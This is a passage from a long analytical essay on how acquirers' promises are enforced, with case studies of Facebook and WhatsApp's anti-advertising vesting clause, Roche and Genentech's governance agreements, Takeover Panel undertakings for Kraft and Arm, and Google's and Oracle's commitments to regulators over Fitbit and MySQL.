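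The 2014 offer was harder to refuse. Facebook (2014) announced a price of $4 billion in cash, $12 billion in shares and $3 billion in stock units for WhatsApp's founders and other staff. Facebook's share price rose before the sale closed in October, which took the total to about $22 billion, roughly a thousand times WhatsApp's revenue of about $20 million. Acton later told an audience at Stanford that he had investors and a minority stake to think about and lacked "the full clout to say no", according to Fortune (2019).

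Zuckerberg and Koum both told the press and investors that the deal was not about advertising. On the call, covered in AdExchanger's *Facebook To Buy Mobile Messaging Service WhatsApp For $16B*, Zuckerberg said he didn't personally think ads were the right way to make money from messaging. But he could change his mind, and the founders wanted something in writing.

### How the clause worked

The clause depended on vesting, under which promised shares arrive in instalments and an employee who leaves early forfeits the rest. In October 2014 Facebook granted Koum 24,853,468 restricted stock units and Acton 12,621,803, each a promise of one share (Facebook, 2014). About 20 per cent would vest in November 2015, 5 per cent in each of the next eight quarters, and 10 per cent in each of the last four, ending in November 2018. If Facebook dismissed either man without cause, or he resigned for "good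 reason", all his units would vest at once.

Terms like that are common for senior executives, and they protect people whom a new owner tries to push out. The founders' protection against advertising was unusual, and probably worked by adding to the list of good reasons for resigning. Harvard's account gives the trigger as "additional monetization initiatives", such as ads. The Next Web, summarising an interview that Acton gave to Forbes in 2018, describes a right that applied if Facebook implemented monetisation methods without the founders' consent. Harvard's version could apply as soon as Facebook held a meeting to plan advertising, while The Next Web's would apply only once somebody saw an ad.

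Facebook's *Form S-8 Registration Statement* (2014), filed that October, and the blank award agreement attached to it, *Form of Notice of Non-Plan Restricted Stock Unit Award*, contain nothing about advertising. The award agreement leaves a space for additional vesting terms and makes the award subject to a separate offer letter, which probably contains the advertising wording.

The award agreement limited who could make a claim. The founders generally could not transfer their units except by will, inheritance or court order, so no users' group or privacy charity could have bought the right to claim from them. Facebook needed the founders' approval to amend the agreement in a way that impaired their rights. But any dispute about its meaning went to the compensation committee of Facebook's board, whose decision was final, subject to a separate arbitration agreement. A founder who wanted his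 shares early would therefore have had to persuade Facebook's directors or, probably, a private arbitrator.

The two awards together covered 37,475,271 shares, worth $2.87 billion at the price in the registration statement. This was about 13 per cent of the $22 billion purchase price and the most that early vesting could have covered at the time. The cost to Facebook was lower, because it would have given the founders the same shares anyway if they had stayed. By vesting the shares early, it would lose an incentive for them to stay and the chance to keep whatever they forfeited by quitting. The number of unvested shares also fell every quarter, and after November 2018 Facebook could add advertising without having to vest any shares early.

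Elsewhere in the deal, Facebook had accepted a much clearer trigger for payment, one that anyone could check. It agreed to pay WhatsApp at least $1 billion if the merger collapsed, principally because regulators refused approval.

### Acton's claim in 2017

WhatsApp dropped its annual fee in January 2016, saying it was holding back growth in developing countries. This left WhatsApp with a billion users and almost no income. Around the same time, Facebook said it would stop increasing the number of ads in its news feed, so it needed other parts of the company to earn more. In August, WhatsApp began sharing users' phone numbers and other data with Facebook.

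Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, then pressed for advertising. Acton suggested giving users a set number of free messages and charging perhaps a tenth of a cent for each one after that, according to PhoneArena's *What led WhatsApp's co-founder to leave Facebook last year*. Facebook's managers rejected the idea. By 2017 they were considering ads in Status, WhatsApp's feature for posts that disappear after a day, and selling tools and analytics to businesses.

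Acton resigned that September. He expected to receive all his stock under the clause, but Zuckerberg disagreed, the NZ Herald reported from the Forbes interview. Facebook's lawyers reportedly argued that the company had explored money-making features but not implemented them. According to Harvard, Acton tried to exercise the clause and gave up when Facebook threatened to fight, but The Next Web reported that he never invoked it. Most likely he raised the claim in conversation and never filed anything.

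If the contract required implementation, the lawyers had a fair point, since no advertisement had yet appeared in WhatsApp. But under that reading the clause gave the founders little protection. If their resistance kept Facebook from implementing advertising, they could not leave with their shares. Facebook could also plan an advertising business throughout the vesting period and launch it the day after the last instalment. If the contract required only an "initiative", Acton's case was much stronger.

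Acton did not sue. Reports of what he gave up range from about $800 million, in TechRepublic's *Meta Accuses FTC Expert of Bias on Final Trial Day*, to about $900 million, in Harvard's account, and most give $850 million. At even odds of winning, the claim was worth about $425 million to him, far more than the legal fees, so he evidently had other reasons for not suing. He was already worth several billion dollars, and the Journal's reporting suggests that both founders wanted to preserve their relationship with Zuckerberg. "I am a sellout. I acknowledge that," he told Forbes. WhatsApp's billion users, who had an interest in whether he pursued the claim, had no say in the decision.

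### Whether the price was high enough

The $850 million was about 3.9 per cent of the purchase price. Axios' *Privacy concerns caused WhatsApp founders to leave Facebook* (2018) estimated that leaving early cost the two founders a combined $1.3 billion or so, about 5.9 per cent of the price.

To deter Facebook, the penalty times the chance of enforcement had to exceed the gain from advertising, which can only be roughly estimated. Facebook needed about $2.2 billion a year from WhatsApp to earn 10 per cent on the $22 billion it paid. Acton reckoned that charging a billion users a dollar a year would bring in $1 billion before costs, but said Google and Facebook "want multibillions of dollars." If advertising could fill the gap of at least $1.2 billion a year indefinitely, it was worth about $12 billion to Facebook at the same 10 per cent. Acton's shares came to 7 per cent of that. At an even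 chance of enforcement, the penalty would have had to exceed $24 billion, more than the purchase price.

So the clause might have delayed advertising, but it could not have kept it out permanently. When Acton resigned, Facebook could launch ads at once or wait 14 months until the last shares vested. On the same assumptions, waiting would cost it about $1.4 billion. Koum's award was nearly twice the size of Acton's, so together they had perhaps $2.5 billion unvested. At an even chance of enforcement, Facebook could expect to lose about $1.25 billion by launching at once. The two figures are close enough that waiting looked sensible, particularly as a new advertising business earns little in its first year.

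WhatsApp might also have ended up with advertising under any owner. Acton testified in the US Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) lawsuit to break up Meta, as Facebook is now called, that an independent WhatsApp could have stuck with subscriptions (The Star, *WhatsApp had no plans to vie with Facebook, co-founder says*, 2025). But the FTC's own expert gave little weight to the founders' objections to ads, because WhatsApp was losing about $138 million a year in 2013 (May, *WhatsApp's founders must 'face reality,' US FTC expert says in Meta trial*, 2025). Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, defended the plan for ads in 2018, arguing that an encrypted app has to earn money somehow and that charging users directly is very hard across many countries. These arguments don't affect what Facebook owed Acton, but they suggest that the founders were relying on the clause to protect WhatsApp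 from a commercial pressure it would have faced anyway.

### After the founders left

Koum announced his departure in April 2018 and planned to leave Facebook's board too. Fortune (2018) reported that he would forfeit 5.8 million shares worth $997.5 million if he left before 15 May without good reason. He stayed on the payroll. Later that year, CNBC's *The WhatsApp founder who left Facebook is still employed* relayed a report that he had not come to work since July and was apparently waiting for his stock to vest. Earlier estimates that he gave up about $400 million roughly match the final instalment, due that November, so he may have lost less than that or nothing. By staying employed, Koum got most of the money without having to argue about what "implementing" meant.

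Regulators could also act on the privacy promises. In 2014 the FTC warned both companies by letter that misrepresenting how WhatsApp protected its users' data could break consumer law or an existing order against Facebook. Facebook told the European Commission that year that it could not reliably match WhatsApp users to Facebook accounts automatically, and the Commission cleared the merger. The Commission later found that the technical means had already existed, and in May 2017 it fined Facebook €110 million (about $122 million), roughly half of one per cent of what Facebook had paid for WhatsApp. Acton said he learned only later that Facebook had several ways to match accounts, including by phone number. The fine was for the misleading answer, not for sharing data, and the Commission let the merger stand.

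Regulators had no promise about advertising to enforce. Facebook put one of its own executives, Chris Daniels, in charge of WhatsApp to find a more lucrative business model. In 2018 a WhatsApp spokesman said that ads would appear in Status the next year, just after the founders' last vesting date, but Facebook then shelved the plan. According to Faster Than Normal, a website that profiles entrepreneurs, WhatsApp introduced ads only in the summer of 2025, in the tab that holds Status rather than among private chats. By then, nearly seven years had passed since the clause could last have cost Facebook anything. If the clause had been the main obstacle, the ads should have come much sooner, so Facebook probably had other reasons to hesitate, such as the risk of driving users to rival apps.

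### Promises that leave with the founder

The right to early vesting belonged to two named employees, WhatsApp's founders. It ended for each of them when he stopped working for Facebook or received his last share, and it did not pass to anyone else. A founder could collect only by resigning, which also ended his right. If Acton had won, Facebook would have paid him $850 million, and one of the two people whose consent it needed would have left.

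Facebook's purchase of Oculus, a maker of virtual reality headsets, shows how much weaker a founder's promise is when no money depends on it. Facebook bought Oculus in spring 2014 and filed its merger agreement on the same day as WhatsApp's, 25 April, as Law Insider's *0001326801-14-000023 Sample Contracts* records. Palmer Luckey, the founder of Oculus, told customers on Reddit that they would not have to log into Facebook every time they used the headset, but this was never a term of the sale. Luckey left in 2017. In 2020 Facebook announced that new users would need a Facebook account, and Luckey replied that the company had approved his assurances when he made them. He had no clause to invoke and no unvested shares to claim, and customers who had relied on his comment had little legal basis to sue. Facebook, by then renamed Meta, dropped the requirement in 2022, after Germany's competition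 authority had opened proceedings over it.

Koum and Acton could have asked for a payment that did not depend on their jobs. For example, Facebook could have agreed to pay $850 million to a privacy charity when WhatsApp first showed an advertisement, whoever was running it by then. That sum would have been too small to stop a company that expected billions, but Facebook would have owed it in 2025. A much larger sum might have ended the negotiation, since Facebook was paying a thousand times revenue and presumably expected to earn it back. Acton has since relied on ownership instead of a contract. In 2018 he put $50 million into a nonprofit foundation to support Signal, a rival encrypted messaging app. The foundation has no shareholders who could sell it to a buyer.

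## Roche's contracts with Genentech

The drug maker Roche put its promises to Genentech in published contracts and in Genentech's charter, and they lasted much longer than the WhatsApp founders' clause. Genentech was founded in 1976 and was among the first companies to make medicines with genetically altered cells. Roche bought about 60 per cent of it in 1990 and the last of the shares in 2009. In between, Genentech mostly ran itself, and Roche could buy out the other shareholders only on terms set in advance.

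### A majority owner with two seats

In September 1990 Genentech's shareholders sold Roche half their shares at $36 each. According to Genentech's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (1995), Roche paid $1,537.2 million for these shares and another $487.3 million for new shares from the company. The total of about $2.02 billion is slightly below the $2.1 billion given in the Los Angeles Times' *Swiss Drug Firm Buys Majority of Genentech Stock* (1990).

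Roche's 60 per cent stake would normally have let it elect Genentech's whole board, but the governance agreement that came with the deal let it choose only two of thirteen directors. Roche could not buy shares that would take it above 75 per cent of the votes. It also could not propose a merger unless Genentech's independent directors, who were neither Genentech officers nor connected with Roche, found that the business had suffered lasting and substantial damage. Genentech's charter also required any merger with Roche to be approved by a majority of the independent directors and by holders of a majority of the shares Roche did not own.

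Roche had its own consent rights under the 1995 version of the agreement. Its directors could block most new share issues and the purchase or sale of any business that made up 10 per cent or more of Genentech's assets, revenue or profit. In board elections, though, Roche had to split its votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders, except when voting for its own nominees. Roche therefore owned most of the shares but lacked the residual control that usually comes with them.

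Genentech wrote in its *Schedule 14D-9* (2009), a formal response to Roche's last takeover offer, that no Roche employee had ever taken part in its day-to-day management. Genentech had an interest in stressing its independence by then, but Roche agreed on the facts. Taylor (2009) reported in *Roche “not prepared to continue the existing relationship” with Genentech* that Roche was complaining about having little say in governance despite owning a majority of the company.

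### The option to buy the rest

Roche also had a call option. Until 30 June 1995, it could make Genentech redeem every share Roche did not own, at prices that were fixed in advance and rose over time, and the shareholders could not refuse. This capped what Roche would have to pay if Genentech's drugs succeeded, and the shareholders would lose any value above the cap.

As the deadline for Roche's option approached, Genentech's directors urged Roche to buy the whole company. Their adviser, Lehman Brothers, thought the shares, then around $50, would fall sharply if Roche let the option lapse, because the prospect of a buyout was holding them up. Almost all Genentech's employees owned shares, so a fall would have made it harder to keep the scientists. Kirk Raab, Genentech's chief executive, sent Roche a proposed "charter" under which a wholly owned Genentech would still run its own research,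 manufacturing and American sales. Roche's executives were interested in the charter but chose not to buy.

Instead, Roche and Genentech extended Roche's option to buy the remaining shares by four years. The price would start at $62.50 a share and rise every quarter to $82 in June 1999, or $82.50 once a court approved the settlement of a shareholder lawsuit. In return, the shareholders got a put option, which let them sell their shares for $60 each in July 1999 if Roche had not bought them by the deadline. At an interest rate of 6 per cent, a certain $60 in July 1999 was worth about $48 in September 1995, when the shares traded at $47.88, so the put alone could justify almost the whole market price.

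Roche also obtained a ten-year option to sell Genentech's new drugs outside the United States, in exchange for paying half of the development costs and a royalty on sales. The two-seat limit on Roche was due to expire in 1995, but Genentech kept it until 1999. Without the extension, Roche could have named most of the directors immediately, though only two of its choices could have had ties to Roche. The shareholders' vote on a merger had no expiry date.

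The parties took unusual care to ensure that someone could enforce the put. If Genentech became insolvent, it might be unable or unwilling to sue Roche, its majority owner, for the money. Genentech therefore irrevocably appointed Citibank as its agent, with a duty to sue Roche in that event, and agreed to deposit $1 million for the costs. Roche promised not to argue that the bank lacked standing. Citibank's duty covered only the payment, not Genentech's independence.

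While negotiating the extension in February 1995, Raab asked Roche to help him get a personal bank loan, and they discussed a $2 million guarantee. Roche declined, and Genentech's board found out only in June. Four independent directors investigated, hired a second investment bank to check the terms and tried without success to improve them. They found no evidence that Raab had bargained less hard as a result, but he resigned in July, and Arthur Levinson, a senior scientist at the company, replaced him. The Pharma Letter's *Genentech and Roche strengthen relationship* reports that the shareholders other than Roche then approved the extension.

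### Bought in June, sold in July

A month before the new deadline, many analysts doubted that Roche would buy, according to Welch, a reporter for the trade publication BioWorld. In June 1999 Roche exercised the option at $82.50 a share, about $3.8 billion in total. Weeks later it sold 20 million shares to the public at $97, and Welch reported that they closed their first day of trading at $127.

Roche had redeemed roughly 46 million shares at $82.50 each. At that closing price, the shares would have been worth about $2 billion more than Roche paid for them. Their former owners had accepted the cap in exchange for the $60 floor, and an investor who bought at $47.88 in September 1995 still made 72 per cent in under four years.

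BioCentury's *Roche's round trip* (1999) calculated that Roche's second sale of Genentech shares, in October, would take its stake back to the 65 per cent it had held before June. Roche sold the shares at $143.50 each, according to Pink Sheet. By March 2000 it had sold about 42 per cent of Genentech for some $9.3 billion, more than twice what it had paid in June, and it still owned a majority.

The governance clauses also changed during the month when Roche was Genentech's sole owner. The old governance agreement ended with the redemption, and because Roche then owned all the shares, it could rewrite Genentech's charter and bylaws without anyone else's approval.

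### The 1999 affiliation agreement

In July 1999, when Roche controlled Genentech, it put new limits on itself in the two companies' *Affiliation Agreement*. It probably did so because of the share sale, since investors would have paid less for shares that a majority owner could later take from them cheaply.

Under the agreement, Roche could merge with Genentech only if it won a majority of the votes cast by the other shareholders or, failing that, paid at least a fair value set by two investment banks. No other shareholder could cast more than 5 per cent of the votes at the meeting, so that a single large fund could not hold up the deal. A committee of independent directors would appoint the banks. Each bank would give a range, and the minimum price was the average of the two midpoints. If one bank estimated $90 to $110 and the other $100 to $120, Roche would have to pay at least $105.

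The agreement protected minority shareholders less than the old charter, which had let them refuse any price. Roche could now take their shares even if they voted no, as long as it paid fair value. The agreement provided strong remedies, since both companies accepted in advance that damages would be inadequate and that either could seek an injunction. But the minority shareholders were not parties to it, and Roche and Genentech could amend it between themselves, subject to the duties that directors and a controlling shareholder owe the minority under Delaware law.

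Genentech's independence had much less protection. Its board now had three Roche directors, three independent directors and the chief executive, but Roche could at any time demand seats in proportion to its shares, rounded up. Its 56 per cent stake entitled it to four of the seven seats, a majority. From 1999 on, Genentech ran itself because Roche chose not to demand those seats.

### From $89 to $95

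In late 2007 Roche wanted to buy more Genentech shares on the market and asked for an amendment that would stop later share issues from diluting the larger stake. The independent directors concluded that the amendment was valuable and refused to approve it without payment. A Roche representative replied that there would be "consequences". On the night of 20 July 2008 Roche offered $89 a share for everything it did not own. (Genentech had split its shares three times since 1999, so this was far more than the old $82.50.)

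Roche had strong commercial reasons to want full ownership. Its option on Genentech's new drugs outside the United States would expire in 2015, and some of its own patents were running out. Ahmed (2009), in *Roche Gets Genentech for US$46.8 B*, called Genentech Roche's best hope for revenue growth.

Genentech's board gave the decision on Roche's bid to a special committee of three independent directors, including co-founder Herbert Boyer. The bid was only 8.8 per cent above the last closing price (Pink Sheet, 2008), and in August the committee turned it down. Roche's bankers then insisted that the committee name a price, and in December the committee asked for $112 a share. Roche made no counteroffer. At the end of January it withdrew the $89 bid and announced a tender offer at $86.50, under which it would buy shares directly from any shareholder willing to sell.

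The tender offer was due to close on 12 March 2009, about a month before Genentech expected results from a large trial of its cancer drug Avastin. The committee advised shareholders to refuse. On 6 March Roche raised its offer to $93 a share, and two days later its chairman, Franz Humer, and the committee's chairman, Charles Sanders, agreed on $95 by telephone.

Roche owned 55.8 per cent of Genentech's 1,053.8 million shares, and minority shareholders owned the remaining 466 million (about 44 per cent). The last column below is that number of minority shares multiplied by the difference from Roche's first bid.

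| Date | Price per share | What happened | Difference for the minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July 2008 | $89.00 | Roche's first bid | – |
| 12 December 2008 | $112.00 | Committee's asking price | +$10.7 billion |
| 30 January 2009 | $86.50 | Roche announces a tender offer | −$1.2 billion |
| 6 March 2009 | $93.00 | Roche raises the tender offer | +$1.9 billion |
| 12 March 2009 | $95.00 | Companies sign a merger agreement | +$2.8 billion |

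The minority therefore gained about $2.8 billion, or 6.7 per cent, between the first and last bids, and $4.0 billion compared with the January tender offer. The increase from the first bid of $89 covered only about a quarter of the gap to the committee's $112. But the S&P 500 index fell by almost 25 per cent between early December and early March, so getting any increase was an achievement. The timing also helped the shareholders, because they had agreed to sell before the Avastin trial missed its main goal in April.

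### What the fair-value clause was worth

The affiliation agreement covered mergers and sales of assets but not tender offers, so Roche could bypass the committee by making a tender offer. It still could not easily force out shareholders who refused to sell. If the offer took Roche above 90 per cent, the agreement required it to complete a merger, for which it had to either win a vote of the remaining shareholders or pay them the fair value set by the banks. Shareholders who held out might therefore get more than those who had sold.

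Holding out was also risky for shareholders. Roche had no duty to buy the remaining shares if it held less than 90 per cent, and it had announced that it would use its right to take control of the board. Some shareholders sued in Delaware, and on 10 March Roche agreed in that case to let the special committee choose the two banks and supervise their work, which made the fair-value clause harder for Roche to manipulate.

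The merger agreement two days later ended the uncertainty for both sides, as Genentech waived the vote and the bank valuation for the final merger and Roche paid everyone $95 a share. In Genentech's *Amendment No. 5 to Schedule 14D-9* (2009), the committee named the certainty of a fixed price as one reason Roche added the last $2. On 466 million shares, that came to about $0.9 billion, the most Roche can have paid for the waiver. The clause probably also helped raise the tender offer from $86.50 to $93, but the committee's refusal and the approaching trial results were also pushing the price up.

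Genentech's committee waived a clause on behalf of the public shareholders, who received the money, and Roche's purchase could go ahead only if the owners of most of the public shares chose to sell. The founders in the robotics example, by contrast, could sell a protection that mattered mostly to people outside the deal.

### Protecting a price and protecting a purpose

The price protection held until 2009 because it was easy to enforce. Investment banks can estimate what a share is worth, large funds had billions of dollars at stake, and Roche could not finish a merger without dealing with the clause. Genentech's independence lacked this support because no bank could have put a fair value on the company's right to choose its research projects, and the special committee's task was to get a good deal for shareholders, who would have no further stake in the research once they sold.

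In September 2008, Humer assured Sanders that it would be critical to set up a governance system that kept Genentech's research and early development autonomous. The committee discussed deal structures that might protect this autonomy and also raise the price. In October, Roche's bankers answered that Roche would consider other structures only after it had completed the purchase, by which time nobody at Genentech could insist on one.

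Genentech's executives had more definite protection. If Roche materially reduced an executive's authority within 18 months of the merger, the executive could resign and collect severance, which for Levinson was three times his salary and average bonus. Like Koum and Acton, they could collect only by leaving. The committee also approved bonuses for staff who stayed, at a cost of about $371 million, according to BioCentury's *Genentech, Roche deal* (2008).

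### Genentech's research after 2009

Roche largely did what Humer had described. It combined Genentech's manufacturing and late-stage drug development with its own, but kept Genentech's research in a separate unit in South San Francisco called Genentech Research and Early Development. The unit chose its projects separately from Roche's own laboratories. Richard Scheller, already Genentech's head of research, ran it until the end of 2014. When Roche cut its research spending in 2012, it decided to close its own site in Nutley, New Jersey.

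Several leaders left soon after the merger. Levinson stepped down as chief executive in 2009 but stayed on as chairman. That year David Ebersman, the finance chief, went to Facebook, and Susan Desmond-Hellmann, who ran drug development, became chancellor of the University of California, San Francisco. Marc Tessier-Lavigne, a senior research executive, left in 2011 to lead Rockefeller University. These departures are weak evidence that Roche interfered. Genentech's directors and executive officers held shares and options worth up to $1.03 billion at the final price, before the cost of exercising the options, so many of them could afford to leave. The three who left the company also found prominent jobs elsewhere.

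Genentech's board no longer provides an outside check on Roche. When Roche made its first bid in 2008, its chief executive, Severin Schwan, described the deal as "above all, about strengthening how we innovate", Pharmaceutical Executive reported. By 2020 he was also chairman of Genentech's board, according to a company filing with the Rhode Island Secretary of State (2020). Roche could merge Genentech's research unit into its own laboratories without anyone else's consent. It has presumably kept them separate because it expects separate teams to find more drugs, and because Genentech's scientists could leave after a merger.

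## Undertakings that regulators can enforce: Arm, Fitbit and MySQL

In 2008 Roche's chairman assured a committee of Genentech directors that the company's research would stay autonomous, but the committee had no further role once Roche owned the shares. A buyer can instead make its promise to a public authority, as an undertaking. The authority remains after the founders have left and the shareholders have been paid, and it can usually demand information from the buyer. Its officials cannot take payment for waiving the undertaking, as the founders in the robotics example could for waiving theirs.

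Regulators can act only within their legal remit, and few want to police a company for longer than five or ten years.

### Kraft and the Somerdale factory

In September 2009 the American food company Kraft said it was considering a bid for Cadbury, the British chocolate maker. Cadbury was planning to close its Somerdale factory in the west of England and move the work to Poland. Kraft said it believed it could keep the factory open. After buying Cadbury in 2010, Kraft announced that Somerdale would close, with 400 jobs lost.

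The Takeover Panel, which regulates bids for British public companies, publicly criticised Kraft and its adviser, the investment bank Lazard. According to the BBC's *Kraft criticised over Cadbury factory pledge*, the Panel accepted that Kraft had spoken in good faith but thought Kraft should not have made such a firm statement without being certain of its facts. Kraft answered that it had "never made a promise or a commitment" and had only stated a belief, which was literally true. The UK Government told a committee of MPs that it would monitor Kraft's other commitments but had limited powers to make the company keep them or even supply information.

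The Panel then amended its rulebook, the Takeover Code, to hold bidders to their stated intentions for 12 months, as Conventus Law (2016) explains. In 2014, the American drug maker Pfizer tried to buy its British rival AstraZeneca. Pfizer wrote to the prime minister, David Cameron, promising, among other things, to base the combined company in Britain. It claimed that its promises were legally binding, Fortune (2016) recounts, but its chief executive then admitted to MPs that there would be job cuts. Pfizer gave up on the bid, so it remained unclear what the Panel could have done if Pfizer had broken its promises.

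### How a post-offer undertaking works

Since January 2015 the Code has let a bidder choose how firmly to commit itself. A bidder that makes a "post-offer intention statement" must be honest and have reasonable grounds at the time. It may change its mind, but within the first 12 months it must consult the Panel and normally explain the change publicly. A bidder that gives a "post-offer undertaking" must do what it promised for as long as the undertaking lasts.

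The Takeover Panel's *Post-Offer Undertakings and Intention Statements* (2014) requires an undertaking to be specific, precise and "capable of objective assessment", and not to depend on the judgement of the bidder's directors. A bidder cannot reserve the right to withdraw because of a "material change of circumstances" or its directors' duties to shareholders. It can ask for release if an event beyond its control makes compliance impossible, but not if compliance only becomes harder. A buyer that had promised to keep a factory open would therefore have to run it at a loss through a recession, unless the undertaking included an exception with a precise financial threshold. A bidder also needs the Panel's consent before relying on any exception, and normally cannot rely on one it triggered itself.

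The bidder must send the Panel written reports, approved by its board, on whether it is complying with its undertakings. The Panel can also make the bidder pay for an independent supervisor who takes instructions from the Panel. CMS Law-Now's *Takeover promises* (2014) likens this supervisor to the trustees who monitor merger remedies. If the bidder still won't comply, the Panel can ask a court to order it to. The Panel wanted early warning because, as it acknowledged, a court may be unable to undo a breach.

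All this raises the chance of enforcement, which was about 25 per cent for the robotics founders. If a supervisor and a willing regulator raised the chances of discovering a breach, going to court and winning to 95, 90 and 80 per cent, the chance of enforcement would be about 68 per cent. The penalty needed to deter a breach would then fall from four times the gain to about one and a half times.

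### SoftBank's five years at Arm

Arm, based in Cambridge, designs processors and licenses the designs to companies that make chips, including Apple and its rival Samsung. In July 2016, weeks after Britain voted to leave the European Union, the Japanese technology and telecoms group SoftBank offered £24.3 billion for Arm, 43 per cent above the market price. SoftBank became the first bidder to give post-offer undertakings. No competition authority had to approve the deal, so SoftBank gave them voluntarily, probably to win over the new government and Arm's board. Theresa May, the new prime minister, spoke to SoftBank's chief executive herself.

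SoftBank undertook, over five years, to at least double Arm's UK staff, increase its staff elsewhere, keep the share of technical employees in line with past trends, and keep the headquarters in Cambridge. In its first announcement, SoftBank (2016) had described keeping the headquarters there only as an intention, but it made this an undertaking in the document sent to shareholders. It attached no conditions to any of the undertakings. It also agreed to have Arm give matching undertakings, and the accountancy firm Grant Thornton became the supervisor.

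City A.M.'s *SoftBank confirms creation of 1,700 UK jobs* reported the starting figures that the companies published for 5 September 2016. Arm had 4,401 employees, of whom about 1,750 were in the UK, and 76.7 per cent were in technical jobs.

The headquarters undertaking was weaker than it sounded. The judge who approved the takeover noticed that Arm only needed a presence in Cambridge "designated" as its global headquarters and did not have to hold board meetings there (Thornton, 2016, *First scheme of arrangement including post-offer undertakings sanctioned by the court*). The judge treated the adequacy of the undertakings as a political matter and did not assess it. Lord Myners, a former City minister, objected at the time that decisions about Arm would now be made in Tokyo (City A.M., *SoftBank “not a good owner” for ARM laments Lord Myners*), and nothing in the undertakings prevented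 that. He also doubted that anyone could enforce SoftBank's promises, but he seems to have been too pessimistic about the one on staff numbers.

TechRadar's *Arm scrambling to meet pledge to double UK headcount* reported that Arm had 3,004 people in the UK by October 2020, about 490 short of its target. It had been adding about 26 a month since the takeover and now needed about 45 a month to meet the deadline, during a pandemic and while SoftBank was trying to sell the company. In 2021 it passed 3,500, according to UKTN (2022). Some of this growth would have happened anyway, but it is hard to explain the faster hiring in the last year without the deadline. The headcount comes from press reports, since neither SoftBank nor Grant Thornton seems to have published a final compliance report. The Takeover Panel could originally choose whether to make such reports public, but its *Statements of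 Intention and Related Matters* (2017) introduced published annual reports on undertakings.

Compliance was fairly cheap for SoftBank. Assuming each of the roughly 1,750 extra employees cost £150,000 a year, the full annual bill was about £260 million, or 1 per cent of what SoftBank had paid for Arm, and SoftBank got their work in return.

The undertakings expired in September 2021. In March 2022, a month after its sale to the American chip maker Nvidia collapsed, Arm said it would cut up to 15 per cent of its staff, according to the BBC's *Chip giant Arm set to axe 15% of its staff*. By October 2022 it had cut about 700 jobs in the UK and 550 elsewhere. The Daily Telegraph's *Arm cuts 40pc of jobs pledged in deal* correctly described the UK cuts as two-fifths of the jobs that SoftBank had promised. Arm had close to 6,400 employees before the cuts, perhaps 2,900 of them abroad, so it cut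 about 20 per cent of its UK staff and 19 per cent of the rest. These similar rates suggest that SoftBank was not waiting for the undertakings to end so that it could move jobs out of Britain. Arm still had about 2,800 people in the UK, 60 per cent more than in 2016. Arm sources told the Telegraph that the cuts fell mainly on administrative staff, while the trade union Unite complained that the company was losing skilled people, according to Computing's *Layoffs at chip designer Arm hit UK hardest*.

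The undertakings did not cover Arm's business model, which mattered most to its customers. Chip makers license designs from Arm partly because it doesn't compete with them. SoftBank said in 2016 that it intended to preserve this "partnership-based business model", but it gave no undertaking to do so. In September 2020 it agreed to sell Arm for up to $40 billion to Nvidia, which competes with many of Arm's licensees. The headcount undertaking had a year left to run and would have continued to bind SoftBank after the sale, when SoftBank would no longer have controlled Arm's hiring. Judging by what the Panel had said about later buyers, Arm's matching undertakings would probably not have bound Nvidia unless Nvidia adopted them.

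In April 2021, a government minister instead intervened in the sale on national security grounds. The UK Government's *Proposed acquisition of ARM Limited by NVIDIA Corporation* cites the Enterprise Act 2002 as the source of the minister's powers. Regulators in other countries also objected, and the parties abandoned the deal before anyone had to decide who was obliged to provide the remaining jobs.

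### Google's promises about Nest and Fitbit

In January 2014, the month it bought DeepMind, Google agreed to pay $3.2 billion for Nest, which made internet-connected thermostats. Nest's founders assured customers in blog posts and interviews that Nest would keep their data separate and would not share it with Google without their permission, but they gave no undertaking to a regulator. The promise lasted while Google ran Nest as a separate business. In 2018 Google merged Nest into its hardware division, and the next year it began moving Nest's customers to Google accounts under Google's own privacy policy. Google published a new promise not to use camera video or sensor readings to personalise advertising, which it can also change. A consumer regulator might have acted if Google had taken the old data without asking, but Google got customers' agreement by asking them to switch accounts.

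Google's purchase of Fitbit, a maker of fitness trackers, went differently because the European Commission, which reviews large mergers for the European Union, had to approve it. The Commission worried that Google would use Fitbit's health data to target advertisements, cut rivals off from that data, or make competing devices work badly with Android phones. It cleared the $2.1 billion deal in December 2020 after Google committed for ten years to store Fitbit health data separately, not use it for advertising, and maintain access for rival apps and device makers. Linklaters' *Google closes its acquisition of Fitbit following European Commission conditional clearance* described the length of the access commitment as unprecedented.

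The European Commission's *Mergers* (2020) made approval of Google's purchase of Fitbit "conditional on full compliance" with the commitments. A monitoring trustee, independent of Google, checks compliance and reports to the Commission. If a company breaches such a condition, the Commission can fine it up to 10 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue, or about $18 billion for Alphabet in 2020. Even if advertising based on Fitbit data were worth the whole $2.1 billion purchase price, a one-in-eight chance of the maximum fine would be enough to deter Google. The Commission rarely imposes fines near the maximum, so the chance would have to be higher in practice. The deterrent still looks stronger than in WhatsApp's case, where the founders had at most a few billion dollars in shares to set against an advertising business worth perhaps $12 billion.

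Google has since moved Fitbit's users to Google accounts, as it did with Nest's, but it cannot start using their health data for advertising without the Commission's agreement, whoever is running Fitbit. Digital Watch's *Google FitBit acquisition approved in the EU with conditions* notes that this protection covers only the European Economic Area (the EU countries and a few neighbours). A Fitbit owner in Ohio depends on Google's own policy, much as a Nest owner does.

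Wolters Kluwer's *Google/Fitbit* criticises the Commission's decision for missing a chance to examine how a dominant company gains from owning many complementary products. Google's commitments address the particular harms that the Commission set out to prove, and promises to a merger authority can hardly go much further.

### Oracle's ten pledges on MySQL

Oracle, the largest seller of database software, agreed in 2009 to buy Sun Microsystems. Sun owned MySQL, a popular database that anyone could use and modify free of charge under an open-source licence. The Commission feared that Oracle would neglect this cheap competitor to its own products. On 14 December Oracle published ten pledges, and *Europe welcomes Oracle concessions on MySQL* (Bicheno, 2009) reprints them. Oracle promised to keep improving MySQL, release new versions under the open-source licence and spend more on its development.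 It also promised to keep MySQL open to other companies' storage engines, the components that read and write the data. The remaining pledges covered matters such as support contracts and advisory boards.

Oracle (2009) explained that it was making these commitments publicly "in order further to reassure the Commission". The Commission called them significant and cleared the deal in January 2010 without formal conditions, so it had no trustee to consult and could not have fined Oracle for breaching a condition. In one of the commitments, however, Oracle promised to extend the licences of storage companies that already had commercial agreements with Sun, and to write that promise into their contracts, so each company could sue if Oracle broke it.

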